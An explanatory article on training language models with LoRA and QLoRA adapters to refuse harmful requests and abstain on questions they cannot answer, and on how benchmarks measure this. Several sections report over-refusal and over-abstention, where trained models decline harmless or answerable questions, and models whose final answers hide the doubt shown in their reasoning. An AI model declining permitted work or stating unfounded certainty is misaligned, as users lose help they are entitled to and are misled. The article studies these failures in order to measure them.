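# Low-rank and quantised finetuning for refusal and abstention in language models, and its effect on general performance

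## What are refusal and abstention, and what does adapter training change in a model?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training the network on a very large body of text and then on smaller sets of good example responses. The model tends to answer whatever the user types, so developers also train it to decline some prompts. Further training of an existing model is called finetuning. Full finetuning may change every weight. Parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT) leaves most of the weights unchanged and trains a small number of parameters, often a set of added matrices called an adapter. Anyone adapting a model on modest hardware has reason to ask whether an adapter is enough to teach the model when to decline, and how the training affects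 its other abilities.

### Abstention and refusal

Abstention means declining to answer because the question is unanswerable or the model is likely to be wrong. For example, a request for the score of a football match played after the model's training data ends is harmless, but any score the model gives will be a guess, so it should say that it does not know. Refusal means declining because fulfilling the request would be harmful or against the rules the model's developer gave it. For example, a model should refuse to give working instructions for a nerve agent, even if it is able to.

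Training data for refusal are easier to reuse across models than training data for abstention. Whether a model should refuse depends on the request and the rules, so one set of harmful requests paired with refusals can serve for many models. But the right time to abstain often depends on which questions the particular model can answer correctly. One model may reliably answer a question about a minor nineteenth-century composer that another gets wrong, and data that suit the first would train the second to give an answer when it should abstain.

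Researchers use "refusal" and "abstention" with overlapping meanings. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and groups the reasons for it under three headings. The first is the query, which may be ambiguous, lack necessary context, or ask for something that no person or model could know. The second is the model's knowledge, which covers questions that have an answer when the model has too little confidence in its own. The third is human values, which covers responses that would compromise safety, privacy or fairness, and requests for the model's personal opinions. When the two terms are used more narrowly, the first two headings are reasons for abstention, and the third is mostly a reason for refusal.

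They also express the scheme in symbols. A score a(x) between 0 and 1 measures how answerable a prompt x is, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in a candidate response y, and h(x, y) measures how well the prompt and response agree with human values. The degree of abstention r(x, y) is 1 if any of the three scores is 0, and 0 if all of them are 1. Otherwise, its value comes from a combining rule that the system's designer picks. A finetuned model doesn't have three separate modules for these scores, so it has to learn from examples something equivalent to the rule that a single score of 0 causes full abstention.

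Other researchers, conversely, use "refusal" to describe abstention. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of models that answer from a supplied text, uses "selective refusal" for declining to answer when that text is inadequate. In one item, the question is whether a car is expensive, but the text gives a price with no benchmark to compare it against.

Abstentions and refusals also tend to be worded differently, though not always. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a second language model judges the responses, with instructions to count a response as an abstention if it uses phrases such as "I don't know" and "I am not sure" or points out a problem in the question. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sets a format for safety training data in which the response to a harmful request opens with an apology or a plain statement that the assistant cannot help, followed by at least two sentences of reasons. Wen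 and colleagues also describe partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer but then offers an answer, which makes it harder to count how often a model declines.

Some evidence suggests that the two behaviours overlap inside the network. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares matched prompts of both types and concludes that models form a shared commitment to decline, which type-specific components then fill in. According to the summary in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers took each type of refusal and averaged the difference in activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output) between prompts that called for declining and their matched controls. The two resulting directions differ geometrically, but pushing the activations along either one produces a similar trade-off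 between refusal and over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests. *Abstention Direction* also finds partly shared directions in its own experiments, which cover all three of the survey's grounds. If this holds more widely, training a model to refuse could make it abstain more, and the reverse. However, the matched prompts are a controlled diagnostic set of single-turn exchanges, and the finding is about activations, so it does not yet show whether adapters and full finetuning differ.

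### How training teaches a model to decline

The simplest method is supervised finetuning. The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, and training adjusts the parameters to maximise the sum, over all pairs and all tokens of each response, of

log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the desired response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, state this objective for full finetuning and keep it unchanged for adapters, with fewer parameters to adjust.

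To teach refusal, developers finetune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, train on such a dataset, once with adapters and once with all weights. To teach abstention, developers first have to find out what the model gets wrong. In a method that Wen and colleagues credit to Yang and colleagues (2023), the model answers a set of questions, and the developer replaces its wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" before finetuning. Because this method concerns only the data, it works with both adapter and full finetuning.

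Training makes certain words more probable after certain prompts, and the objective has no explicit term for knowledge or harm. A model can therefore learn to respond to a cue that tracks its own ignorance, or to something shallower, such as the topic or phrasing of the questions it got wrong. It can also become more likely to decline prompts of all kinds. Declining a question it could have answered correctly is called over-abstention, which the survey lists as a known hazard of supervised finetuning.

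In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a better and a worse response to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used form, a developer can discourage both wrong answers and needless abstention by ranking "I don't know" above a wrong answer and a right answer above "I don't know".

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To teach abstention, the reward function might score a correct answer highest, an abstention lower and an error lowest. An algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) then uses these scores to update the model.

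### LoRA, step by step

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A layer receives a vector x of length k, multiplies it by a d × k matrix W, and passes on the product Wx. Full finetuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW has as many free entries as W.

Hu and colleagues guessed that most of this freedom is unnecessary, because the change that adapts a model to a task has a low "intrinsic rank". They therefore fixed the form of the change in advance, as the product of two thin matrices. This is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

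W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The computation uses W, but W stays frozen and training changes only A and B. Before training, the developer chooses the constant α, which sets the strength of the update.

A reduces the input x to r numbers, B expands those into a vector of length d, and the layer adds this vector, scaled by α/r, to the usual Wx. The adapter can therefore move the layer's output only within the r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of B. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds a multiple of b whose size depends on how well x matches a. Shifting the output in a certain direction when the input has a certain feature is about the simplest form a learned tendency to decline could take.

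A starts with random entries and B with zeros. Their product is zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model (the model from which the run starts) until the first update. If G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to W′, the chain rule gives a gradient of (α/r)GAᵀ for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A. The gradient for A is zero while B is zero, so the first update changes only B, and changes to A start to affect the model only as B grows. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from an AI company on adapter and full finetuning of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, describes the effect of starting B at zero as an implicit schedule, in which the effective learning rate rises during the run.

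Dividing by r keeps the expected size of the first update the same at every rank, because BA is a sum of r products of one column and one row, and the division turns that sum into an average. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, but was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning. A study that uses the same learning rate for low-rank and full finetuning therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage, which is worth checking in any comparison.

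A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in models of seven or eight billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, A and B have 32 × (4096 + 4096) = 262,144 entries in total, or 1.6% as many. At rank 1 they have 8,192, or 0.05%. Thinking Machines put the total for rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B at about three million parameters.

Developers also choose which matrices get an adapter, and a description of a LoRA experiment is incomplete without that choice. Each block of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and holds more of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, in models up to GPT-3, and for some years many others did the same. But *QLoRA* (Dettmers,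 Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that matching full finetuning on the original LLaMA 7B required adapters on all the linear layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, with nearly equal parameter counts.

After training, the developer can merge the adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result as a matrix of the original shape. Subtracting (α/r)BA from the merged matrix recovers W. The merged model runs as fast as the original. Older adapter designs inserted extra layers that the hardware must process in sequence, and Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20 to 30% on GPT-2 medium with short inputs processed one at a time. An operator who leaves the adapter unmerged can swap it for another while the base model stays in memory.

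After merging, all 16.8 million entries in the matrix may differ from their old values, so adapter training does not confine the change to 1.6% of the model's weights. It instead limits the change in the matrix to a small number of independent directions.

### QLoRA: the same adapter on a four-bit model

LoRA reduces the number of weights a developer has to train, but the frozen weights still have to fit in memory. QLoRA, developed by Dettmers and colleagues, stores each frozen weight in four bits. It splits each weight matrix into blocks of 64 weights, scales each block to between −1 and 1 by dividing by its largest absolute value, and rounds each scaled weight to the nearest of sixteen fixed levels. These levels form a data type called 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), and they are spaced more closely near zero because trained weights follow a roughly normal distribution around zero. Each block's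 largest absolute value is also stored as its scaling constant. Storing these constants in 32 bits would add half a bit per weight, but QLoRA quantises them too, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight.

The weights are stored in this format, but the matrix multiplication uses 16-bit values. When the forward pass reaches a layer, the software looks up each level and multiplies it by the constant for its block to produce a 16-bit matrix. This step, called dequantisation, does not recover the precision lost in rounding. The layer multiplies its input by that matrix and adds the output of the adapter, which stays in 16 bits throughout. The backward pass dequantises the weights again because the training signal has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones, but training updates only A and B.

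The adapter is trained with the rounded weights in place, so in principle it can compensate for some of the rounding. Merging is more complicated, because the entries of the dequantised matrix plus BA generally do not fall on the sixteen levels. The developer must therefore keep the adapter separate, store the merged matrix in 16 bits, or round again.

The weights of a model with seven billion parameters take 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Dettmers and colleagues report a higher figure of 5,048 MB for a four-bit LLaMA 7B during training, presumably because the parts outside the linear layers stay at higher precision. The LoRA parameters take only 26 MB. Full finetuning needs far more than 14 GB because it also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages for every weight. For a model with 65 billion parameters, they report more than 780 GB for regular 16-bit finetuning and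 under 48 GB for QLoRA. The 780 GB figure implies 12 bytes per weight, or about 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The claim that QLoRA matches 16-bit full finetuning rests on general benchmarks and on models from 2023 or earlier, and the comparison did not cover refusal or abstention. The recipe was still in use in 2026, when *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* used NF4 storage and doubly quantised constants.

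Several variants of LoRA appear in the literature on refusal and abstention. DoRA splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, learns the magnitude separately and applies LoRA to the direction. *ChainDoRA* (2026) notes that the result can still be merged into the original weights. *AdaLoRA* (2023) places a diagonal matrix between LoRA's two thin matrices, A and B, and prunes the less important diagonal entries. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) describes this as allocating rank according to its effect on the loss. *LoRA+* (2024) keeps LoRA's original form but gives B a higher learning rate than A, at a fixed ratio.

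Claims that one variant beats another call for some caution. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers that propose PEFT methods, and only nine clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival. It also compared six methods, including LoRA and DoRA, and found that task scores were often close once each method had its own learning rate. The more persistent differences were in forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had.

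### Why adapters might matter for declining

One reason to train adapters is that they need less storage and computation than full finetuning. Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Laboratory-Scale AI*, used QLoRA at rank 32 to finetune chat models of seven billion parameters on a single inexpensive GPU, and abstention was among the behaviours they tested. They give the size of a saved copy of a fully finetuned model as about 13.5 GB, and that of the LoRA weights alone as about 260 MB. The saving in computation is smaller. For an N × N matrix, full finetuning needs N² multiplications in the forward pass and 2N² in the backward pass, half of the latter to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA replaces that gradient computation with a much smaller one, which leaves slightly more than two thirds of the total. These savings are useful for refusal and abstention because it usually takes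 several attempts to find the balance between declining too little and too much. A laboratory with one GPU can train a dozen adapters on different mixtures of answered and declined questions and keep them all.

The other reason is that low rank limits how much training can change the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how full finetuning on refusals changed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. In most layers the change had a stable rank, a measure of how many directions carry a substantial share of it, of between 40 and 100. Earlier research had traced refusal to one direction or a few. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that the surplus directions, which a rank-1 adapter doesn't have, interfere with reasoning and so produce the safety tax, the loss of reasoning performance that others had reported after such training. Wen and colleagues cite a similar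 idea from Brahman and colleagues, who found in work on abstention that LoRA acted as a regulariser, meaning that it kept training from changing the model more than necessary.

The argument that low rank protects a model's existing abilities is plausible but has gaps. Rank limits the number of directions in which each matrix can change, but not the size of the change, so a rank-1 update with a large α or a high learning rate can still do damage. The model also contains hundreds of adapted matrices with nonlinear operations between them, so the combined effect of many rank-1 changes on its behaviour need not be simple. Thinking Machines found that LoRA at sufficient rank reached the same loss as full finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets, so the rank limit was not restricting what the model learned. It might still protect existing abilities, since many different changes can fit the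 same training examples and a low-rank one may disturb less, but showing this requires measuring forgetting directly.

The argument also suits refusal better than abstention. In the simplified linear model that Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse, LoRA fits a new task well only if the task needs no more dimensions than the rank allows. Recognising harmful requests may well meet that condition. Abstention requires separating what the model knows from what it doesn't across every subject in its training data, and there is no obvious reason why a few dimensions should be enough for that.

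## How is declining measured, and how can the measurement mislead?

Most benchmarks score a declined question as zero, the same as a wrong answer. This matters little while models answer nearly everything, but it becomes a problem once a model has been trained to decline. Researchers who study abstention therefore sort responses more finely, starting from what the model could answer before training. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) test the model on the questions before finetuning and label those it answers correctly "known" and the rest "unknown". After training, the model should still answer the known questions and abstain on the unknown ones.

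In an invented test of 1,000 questions, the base model answers 600 correctly (the known questions) and 400 wrongly (the unknown ones). After abstention training, the model abstains on 300 of the unknown questions and 90 of the known ones. It answers the other 510 known questions correctly and the other 100 unknown questions wrongly. The table gives the usual measures for this model and for one that abstains on every question.

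| Measure | Definition | Trained model | Model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 390/1,000 = 39% | 100% |
| Recall | abstentions on unknown questions ÷ unknown questions | 300/400 = 75% | 100% |
| Precision | abstentions on unknown questions ÷ all abstentions | 300/390 = 77% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Over-abstention rate | abstentions on known questions ÷ known questions | 90/600 = 15% | 100% |
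| Coverage | questions answered ÷ all questions | 610/1,000 = 61% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | correct answers ÷ questions answered | 510/610 = 84% | undefined |
| Overall accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 510/1,000 = 51% | 0% |

The model that always abstains has perfect recall but is useless. Its precision of 40% is just the share of unknown questions in the test, and any model's precision depends on that share. If the test had 900 known and 100 unknown questions, and the trained model still abstained on 15% of the known and 75% of the unknown ones, it would abstain correctly 75 times and needlessly 135 times. Its precision would be 36% instead of 77%, with no change in its behaviour. A model can also raise its accuracy on answered questions by answering only the easiest ones, so that accuracy means little unless coverage is reported with it.

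Papers also define recall differently. The formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues adds wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, on the view that the model should have abstained on those too. The invented example has no such errors, so both formulas give 75%. But if the trained model had forgotten the answers to 60 of its 510 known questions and got them wrong, recall by the survey's formula would fall to 300/460, or 65%, even though the model abstained on exactly the same questions.

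The split into known and unknown questions is approximate. An and Xu give an example in which the initial model got a trivia question right in 70% of sampled answers, so a single attempt could label it known or unknown. Their scheme also has no category for unknown questions that the trained model answers correctly. Their results must include some, since their reinforcement learning method raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel, the dataset they trained on, from 48.8% to 59.4%. At least a tenth of the questions therefore moved from wrong to right.

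Some researchers combine the measures into one score, which can go badly wrong. An and Xu examine an earlier Reliability Score, which equals

coverage × (share of responses that are not wrong) + (1 − coverage) × overall accuracy.

On a test containing only unknown questions, a model that abstains every time has zero coverage and zero accuracy, so it scores 0. A model that makes up wrong answers to half the questions gets a higher score, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

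An and Xu's replacement is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for abstaining. Each F1 is itself the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall. In the invented example, the trained model gets 0.84 for answering and 0.76 for abstaining, for a combined score of 0.80, while the model that always abstains gets a combined score of 0. This is an improvement, but An and Xu have to drop the answering F1 on the test with only unknown questions. Otherwise, the model that guesses half the time would score 0 and the perfect abstainer's score would be undefined. Publishing the raw counts avoids this problem and lets readers compute whichever score they prefer.

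### Forgetting or declining?

In the invented example, overall accuracy falls from 60% to 51% although the model has lost no knowledge. A second model that never abstains and has forgotten the answers to 90 of the 600 known questions would also score 51%. A benchmark table would show the same nine-point loss for both, but the first model gives 100 wrong answers and the second gives 490.

Counting declined questions separately makes it much easier to distinguish forgetting from abstention. An and Xu tested R-Tuning, a method that finetunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 26.3%. (They list no adapter settings, so this is evidence about measurement and not about LoRA.) Accuracy alone doesn't show how much of this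 42-point fall is forgetting, but their published F1 scores allow an estimate if one assumes, as their scheme does, that the trained model gets none of the questions it previously got wrong right. About 35 of the 42 points come from questions the model previously got right and now declines, and about 7 from questions it previously got right and now answers wrongly.

Some of those 35 points could still reflect forgetting, because an abstention doesn't show whether the model could have answered. To find out, a tester has to remove the option to decline. In forced-choice scoring, the tester supplies several possible answers and counts the one the model rates most probable as its answer. With open questions, the tester can instead instruct the model never to abstain.

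*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used both checks on LoRA adapters. The rank-16 adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices of OLMo 3 7B Instruct and were trained on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to abstain when the model's estimated chance of being right was below a threshold given in the prompt. With a threshold of 75%, the adapted model answered about 1% of questions, so an ordinary accuracy score would have been close to zero. The model had kept its knowledge, though. When the prompt told it never to abstain, its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than before training, and on multiple-choice questions it was 0.2 points higher.

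Both checks have limits. Moon's training data included prompts with the never-abstain instruction, always paired with an answer, so the adapters were trained to obey it. An adapter trained without such prompts might keep abstaining and appear to have forgotten. Forced choice doesn't depend on obeying that instruction, but picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it, so a model could lose some ability to recall facts without its score dropping much.

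### Deciding which responses count as declining

All of these measures require a person or a program to decide whether a response declines. The cheapest method is keyword matching, where a program searches for phrases such as "I don't know". Another language model can also judge each response. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use it on a sample to check one of the automatic methods.

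Moon compared a keyword rule and two model judges with reference labels on 240 randomly chosen replies, each graded as correct, wrong or abstained. The keyword rule checked the first sentence of a reply for ten phrases, including "not sure" and "cannot answer". If it found none, it searched the reply for the correct answer. Its grades matched the reference labels 83.8% of the time, against 97.1% and 95.4% for the two model judges. Moon wrote the reference labels with a Claude model as second rater, so they are not purely human.

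Most of the measurement problems came from replies that abstained without saying so at the start. When the prompt stated only a scoring rule, 12.7% of replies abstained in the first sentence and another 7.7% abstained in some other way. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were of the second kind. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the keyword rule counted 1%.

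Abstention training usually teaches a model one fixed phrase, which a keyword rule catches every time, but the base model abstains in varied wording that the rule often misses. Comparing keyword counts before and after finetuning can therefore show a large gain in abstention when part of the change is only in the wording.

Model judges make mistakes too. *AbstentionBench*, a large public test of abstention, uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as its judge. Its developers labelled 300 responses by hand, discussed every disagreement, and used half of the labels to refine the judge and half to test it. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. About one in seven of the responses it marked as abstentions were not, and it missed about one in six real ones. GPT-4o had nearly the same accuracy as a judge, with fewer false alarms but more misses. The judge's prompt also includes the label for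 whether the model should abstain on that question, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Including the label could bias the judge towards finding abstentions where they are expected, which would inflate every model's score.

The definition of abstention in that prompt is broad. If a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, replying that leopards have no wings counts as an abstention. So does an answer about current events with a disclaimer about the date of the model's training data. A model could do well on such a test whether it never says "I don't know" or has been trained to say only that.

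### AbstentionBench

Researchers at Meta built the benchmark by reviewing 82 existing datasets and keeping those in which at least some questions call for abstention. They added three of their own, for a total of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They left out unsafe requests, so the benchmark covers abstention but not refusal. The labels come from the datasets and don't depend on what a particular model knows, so recall here is the share of questions labelled unanswerable on which a model abstains. The table groups the datasets by reason for abstaining and gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's recall. CoCoNot and Known Unknown Questions (KUQ) contain several types of question, so they appear in more than one row.

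| Reason to abstain | Datasets | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer, or the model cannot do the task | BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | 79% |
| The question assumes something false | FalseQA, (QA)², parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | 53% |
| The answer may have changed since training | FreshQA, part of CoCoNot | 95% |
| The answer depends on personal views or experience | MoralChoice, parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | 73% |
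| The supplied context lacks a needed fact | ALCUNA, BBQ, BIG-Bench Disambiguate, MediQ, MuSiQue, QASPER, SQuAD 2.0, WorldSense, UMWP, GSM8K-Abstain, GPQA-Abstain, MMLU-Math-Abstain | 69% |
| The user's meaning is unclear | SituatedQA (geographical part), parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | 82% |

Recall varies far more between individual datasets than between these groups. Across the models tested, it ranged from nearly perfect on BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, which asks about things like future events, to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with all patient information removed. The mathematics and science sets also remove context, by deleting everything before the final question, and the no-context test of Wolfe and colleagues is similar. Even among the mathematics and science sets, results differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K-Abstain,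 70% of the problems in MMLU-Math-Abstain and 53% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Abstain. A single average over 20 datasets therefore depends heavily on which datasets it includes.

Some labels also go out of date. The developers treat a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. A model trained on later text may know the new answer, and abstaining would then be a mistake.

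Among the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1, larger models did little better than small ones. Average recall was 66%, 64% and 68% at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and differences that small mean little when the judge errs on 12% of responses. Size made more difference in Tülu 3, a set of models that other developers made by training Llama 3.1 further. Its final versions had recall of 51% at 8 billion parameters and 66% at 70 billion. Size may matter less than the combination of size and training recipe.

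Training for step-by-step reasoning had a much clearer effect. The benchmark compares two reasoning models with the models they were trained from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had recall of 46%, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B had 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by three and five points. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

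One GSM8K-Abstain item has its context removed, leaving only the question of how many bolts something takes in total. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that it needed more context and that the question might be about the Golden Gate Bridge, then gave a final answer of 1,000,000. The developers often found doubt in the reasoning that was missing from the final answer. They suggest that this happens because models are rewarded only for definite correct answers. Consistent with this, the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, which rewards verifiably correct answers, slightly lowered recall at both model sizes.

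A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. Most models had precision close to 100% on most datasets, so over-abstention was rare. But these models were released in early 2025 or before, and the benchmark's developers trained none of them to abstain, so precision may not be as high in a model that has had abstention training. The benchmark also did not compare adapters with full finetuning.

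### Testing for over-refusal

Tests of refusal need the same two-sided design. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses corresponds to recall, and the survey by Wen and colleagues lists the attack success rate, the share it fails to refuse, as the inverse of this measure. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so a test also needs harmless ones. Most models answer nearly all ordinary harmless requests, so the test needs harmless requests that look harmful.

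XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, was written by hand to measure over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that share words or structure with unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, which show whether a model avoids over-refusal by complying with everything. OR-Bench, from the same year, has about 80,000 prompts, made by using language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and to filter the results. It includes a subset of about 1,000 prompts that models refuse most often, and 600 harmful prompts for contrast.

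XSTest is small enough that a few prompts can move a score by a percentage point or more, so small differences between two finetuned models are unreliable. OR-Bench is larger and avoids this problem, but it relies on language models to label prompts as harmless. Neither test estimates how often a model refuses harmless requests in everyday use, because both consist of prompts chosen to provoke refusal. They are best for comparing a model before and after training.

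Scoring refusals raises the same issue as scoring abstentions. Röttger and colleagues sort responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and a study that merges full and partial refusals will report more over-refusal than one that doesn't.

### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, a model that is only 20% sure should still guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore proposed telling the model the scoring rule, under which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, a number between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being correct earns p points on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than t. An equivalent version gives abstentions 0 points and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, which is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

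The rule changes which model scores better in the invented example. At t = 0.75, the base model scores (600 − 3 × 400)/1,000 = −0.60 and the trained model scores (510 − 3 × 100)/1,000 = 0.21, so the trained model does much better despite its lower overall accuracy. At t = 0.9, the trained model scores −0.39, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always abstaining. The right amount of abstention depends on how harmful errors are, but a benchmark that reports only accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

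A model given such a rule should abstain more as t rises. Moon tested this with 1,000 short factual questions on four families of open models with three to eight billion parameters, each at three stages of training. At t = 0.75, models given only the rule abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with the rule if the model's confidence stayed the same. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

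One possible explanation is that the models lacked an accurate estimate of how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by stating the probability in the prompt, along with the rule and the model's own candidate answer, and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.037. Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also hardly changed how often they abstained as the threshold rose. Two of them responded to the stated probability, but this did not carry over to decisions about their own answers.

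The study is a single-author preprint that covers only short factual questions and open models. According to Moon's summary, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, although at t = 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The failure to adjust abstention to t may therefore be specific to smaller models. The evidence for an effect of wording is stronger, because the line naming the abstention reply increased abstention in all the models tested.

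Moon also tried making the decision outside the model. A program asked the model whether its own answer was true, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded t. At t = 0.5, this outside threshold answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while the prompt with the "I abstain" line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. Under the stated rule, the outside threshold gained more than three times as much over always abstaining, although the prompt looks better if judged only by accuracy on answered questions. The advantage depended on calibrating with similar questions. The outside threshold did worse than always abstaining when Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and tested it at t = 0.75 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things.

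The LoRA adapters that Moon trained to follow the thresholds were just as sensitive to wording. They were trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where they should have answered more. At 0.75 they answered 1%, but at least 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. An instruction unrelated to abstention could therefore determine whether the same adapter appeared to abstain on nearly everything or almost nothing. The adapters also did not score detectably better at 0.75 than the best of three methods that changed only the prompt. A study that credits an adapter with teaching abstention needs to show what the base model does when the prompt offers it the option.

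## Can adapter training teach a model to say that it does not know?

Most attempts to finetune a model for abstention follow a method that Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *R-Tuning*. They observed that ordinary finetuning pushes a model to answer every question, so it makes something up when it doesn't know the relevant facts. They instead built the training data around what the model already knows.

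### The standard recipe

The developer asks the base model a set of questions and sorts them into known and unknown by whether the model answers correctly. The finetuning targets are the reference answers for the known questions and "I don't know" for the unknown ones.

R-Tuning samples one answer per question, while the method of Yang and colleagues samples several and bases the training target on the share that are correct. In the general recipe, the developer picks a threshold and replaces the target for every question whose share of correct answers falls below it.

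The main, milder version in *R-Tuning* kept the reference answer for every question and added a statement of whether the model was sure. A variant replaced answers with "I don't know", and most later studies that use R-Tuning as a baseline mean this variant. On questions that have no answer, the variant abstained at a very high rate, while the pretrained models and models finetuned on unchanged answers rarely did. The original experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Researchers have since run the recipe with both LoRA and full finetuning.

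Adapter training works fairly well on questions similar to the training data. When An and Xu applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct, the share of ParaRel questions the model answered correctly fell from 48.8% to 40.5%. Their F1 scores imply that the trained model abstained on about 75% of the unknown questions and 14% of the known ones, assuming it correctly answered none of the questions it had got wrong before training.

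### Why the recipe causes over-abstention

Over-abstention is often worse than that. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a fall in accuracy after such training from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA, and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google. Some of this fall could be due to forgetting, but the paper attributes it to over-abstention, which it traces to two conflicts in the training data.

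In a static conflict, two questions have nearly the same internal representation but opposite targets. For example, a model may answer "Chicago" both when asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in and when asked the same about Chicago Rockford International Airport. The answer is right only for O'Hare, so the recipe trains the model to say "Chicago" to the first question and "I don't know" to the second. To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues matched each question whose target was "I don't know" with the most similar question that had kept its answer. In several combinations of model and dataset, a substantial share of these pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction.

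The training objective explains how such pairs can lead to over-abstention. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some group apart, and a share q of them have the target "I don't know". The loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of q on every question in the group. If q is above one half and the model always outputs its most probable reply, it will abstain on the whole group, including the questions it used to answer correctly. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, four out of five training examples had the target "I don't know", which makes this outcome more likely. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) fixed the number of training examples at 20,000 and found that a larger share of real answers raised the rates of both correct and wrong answers.

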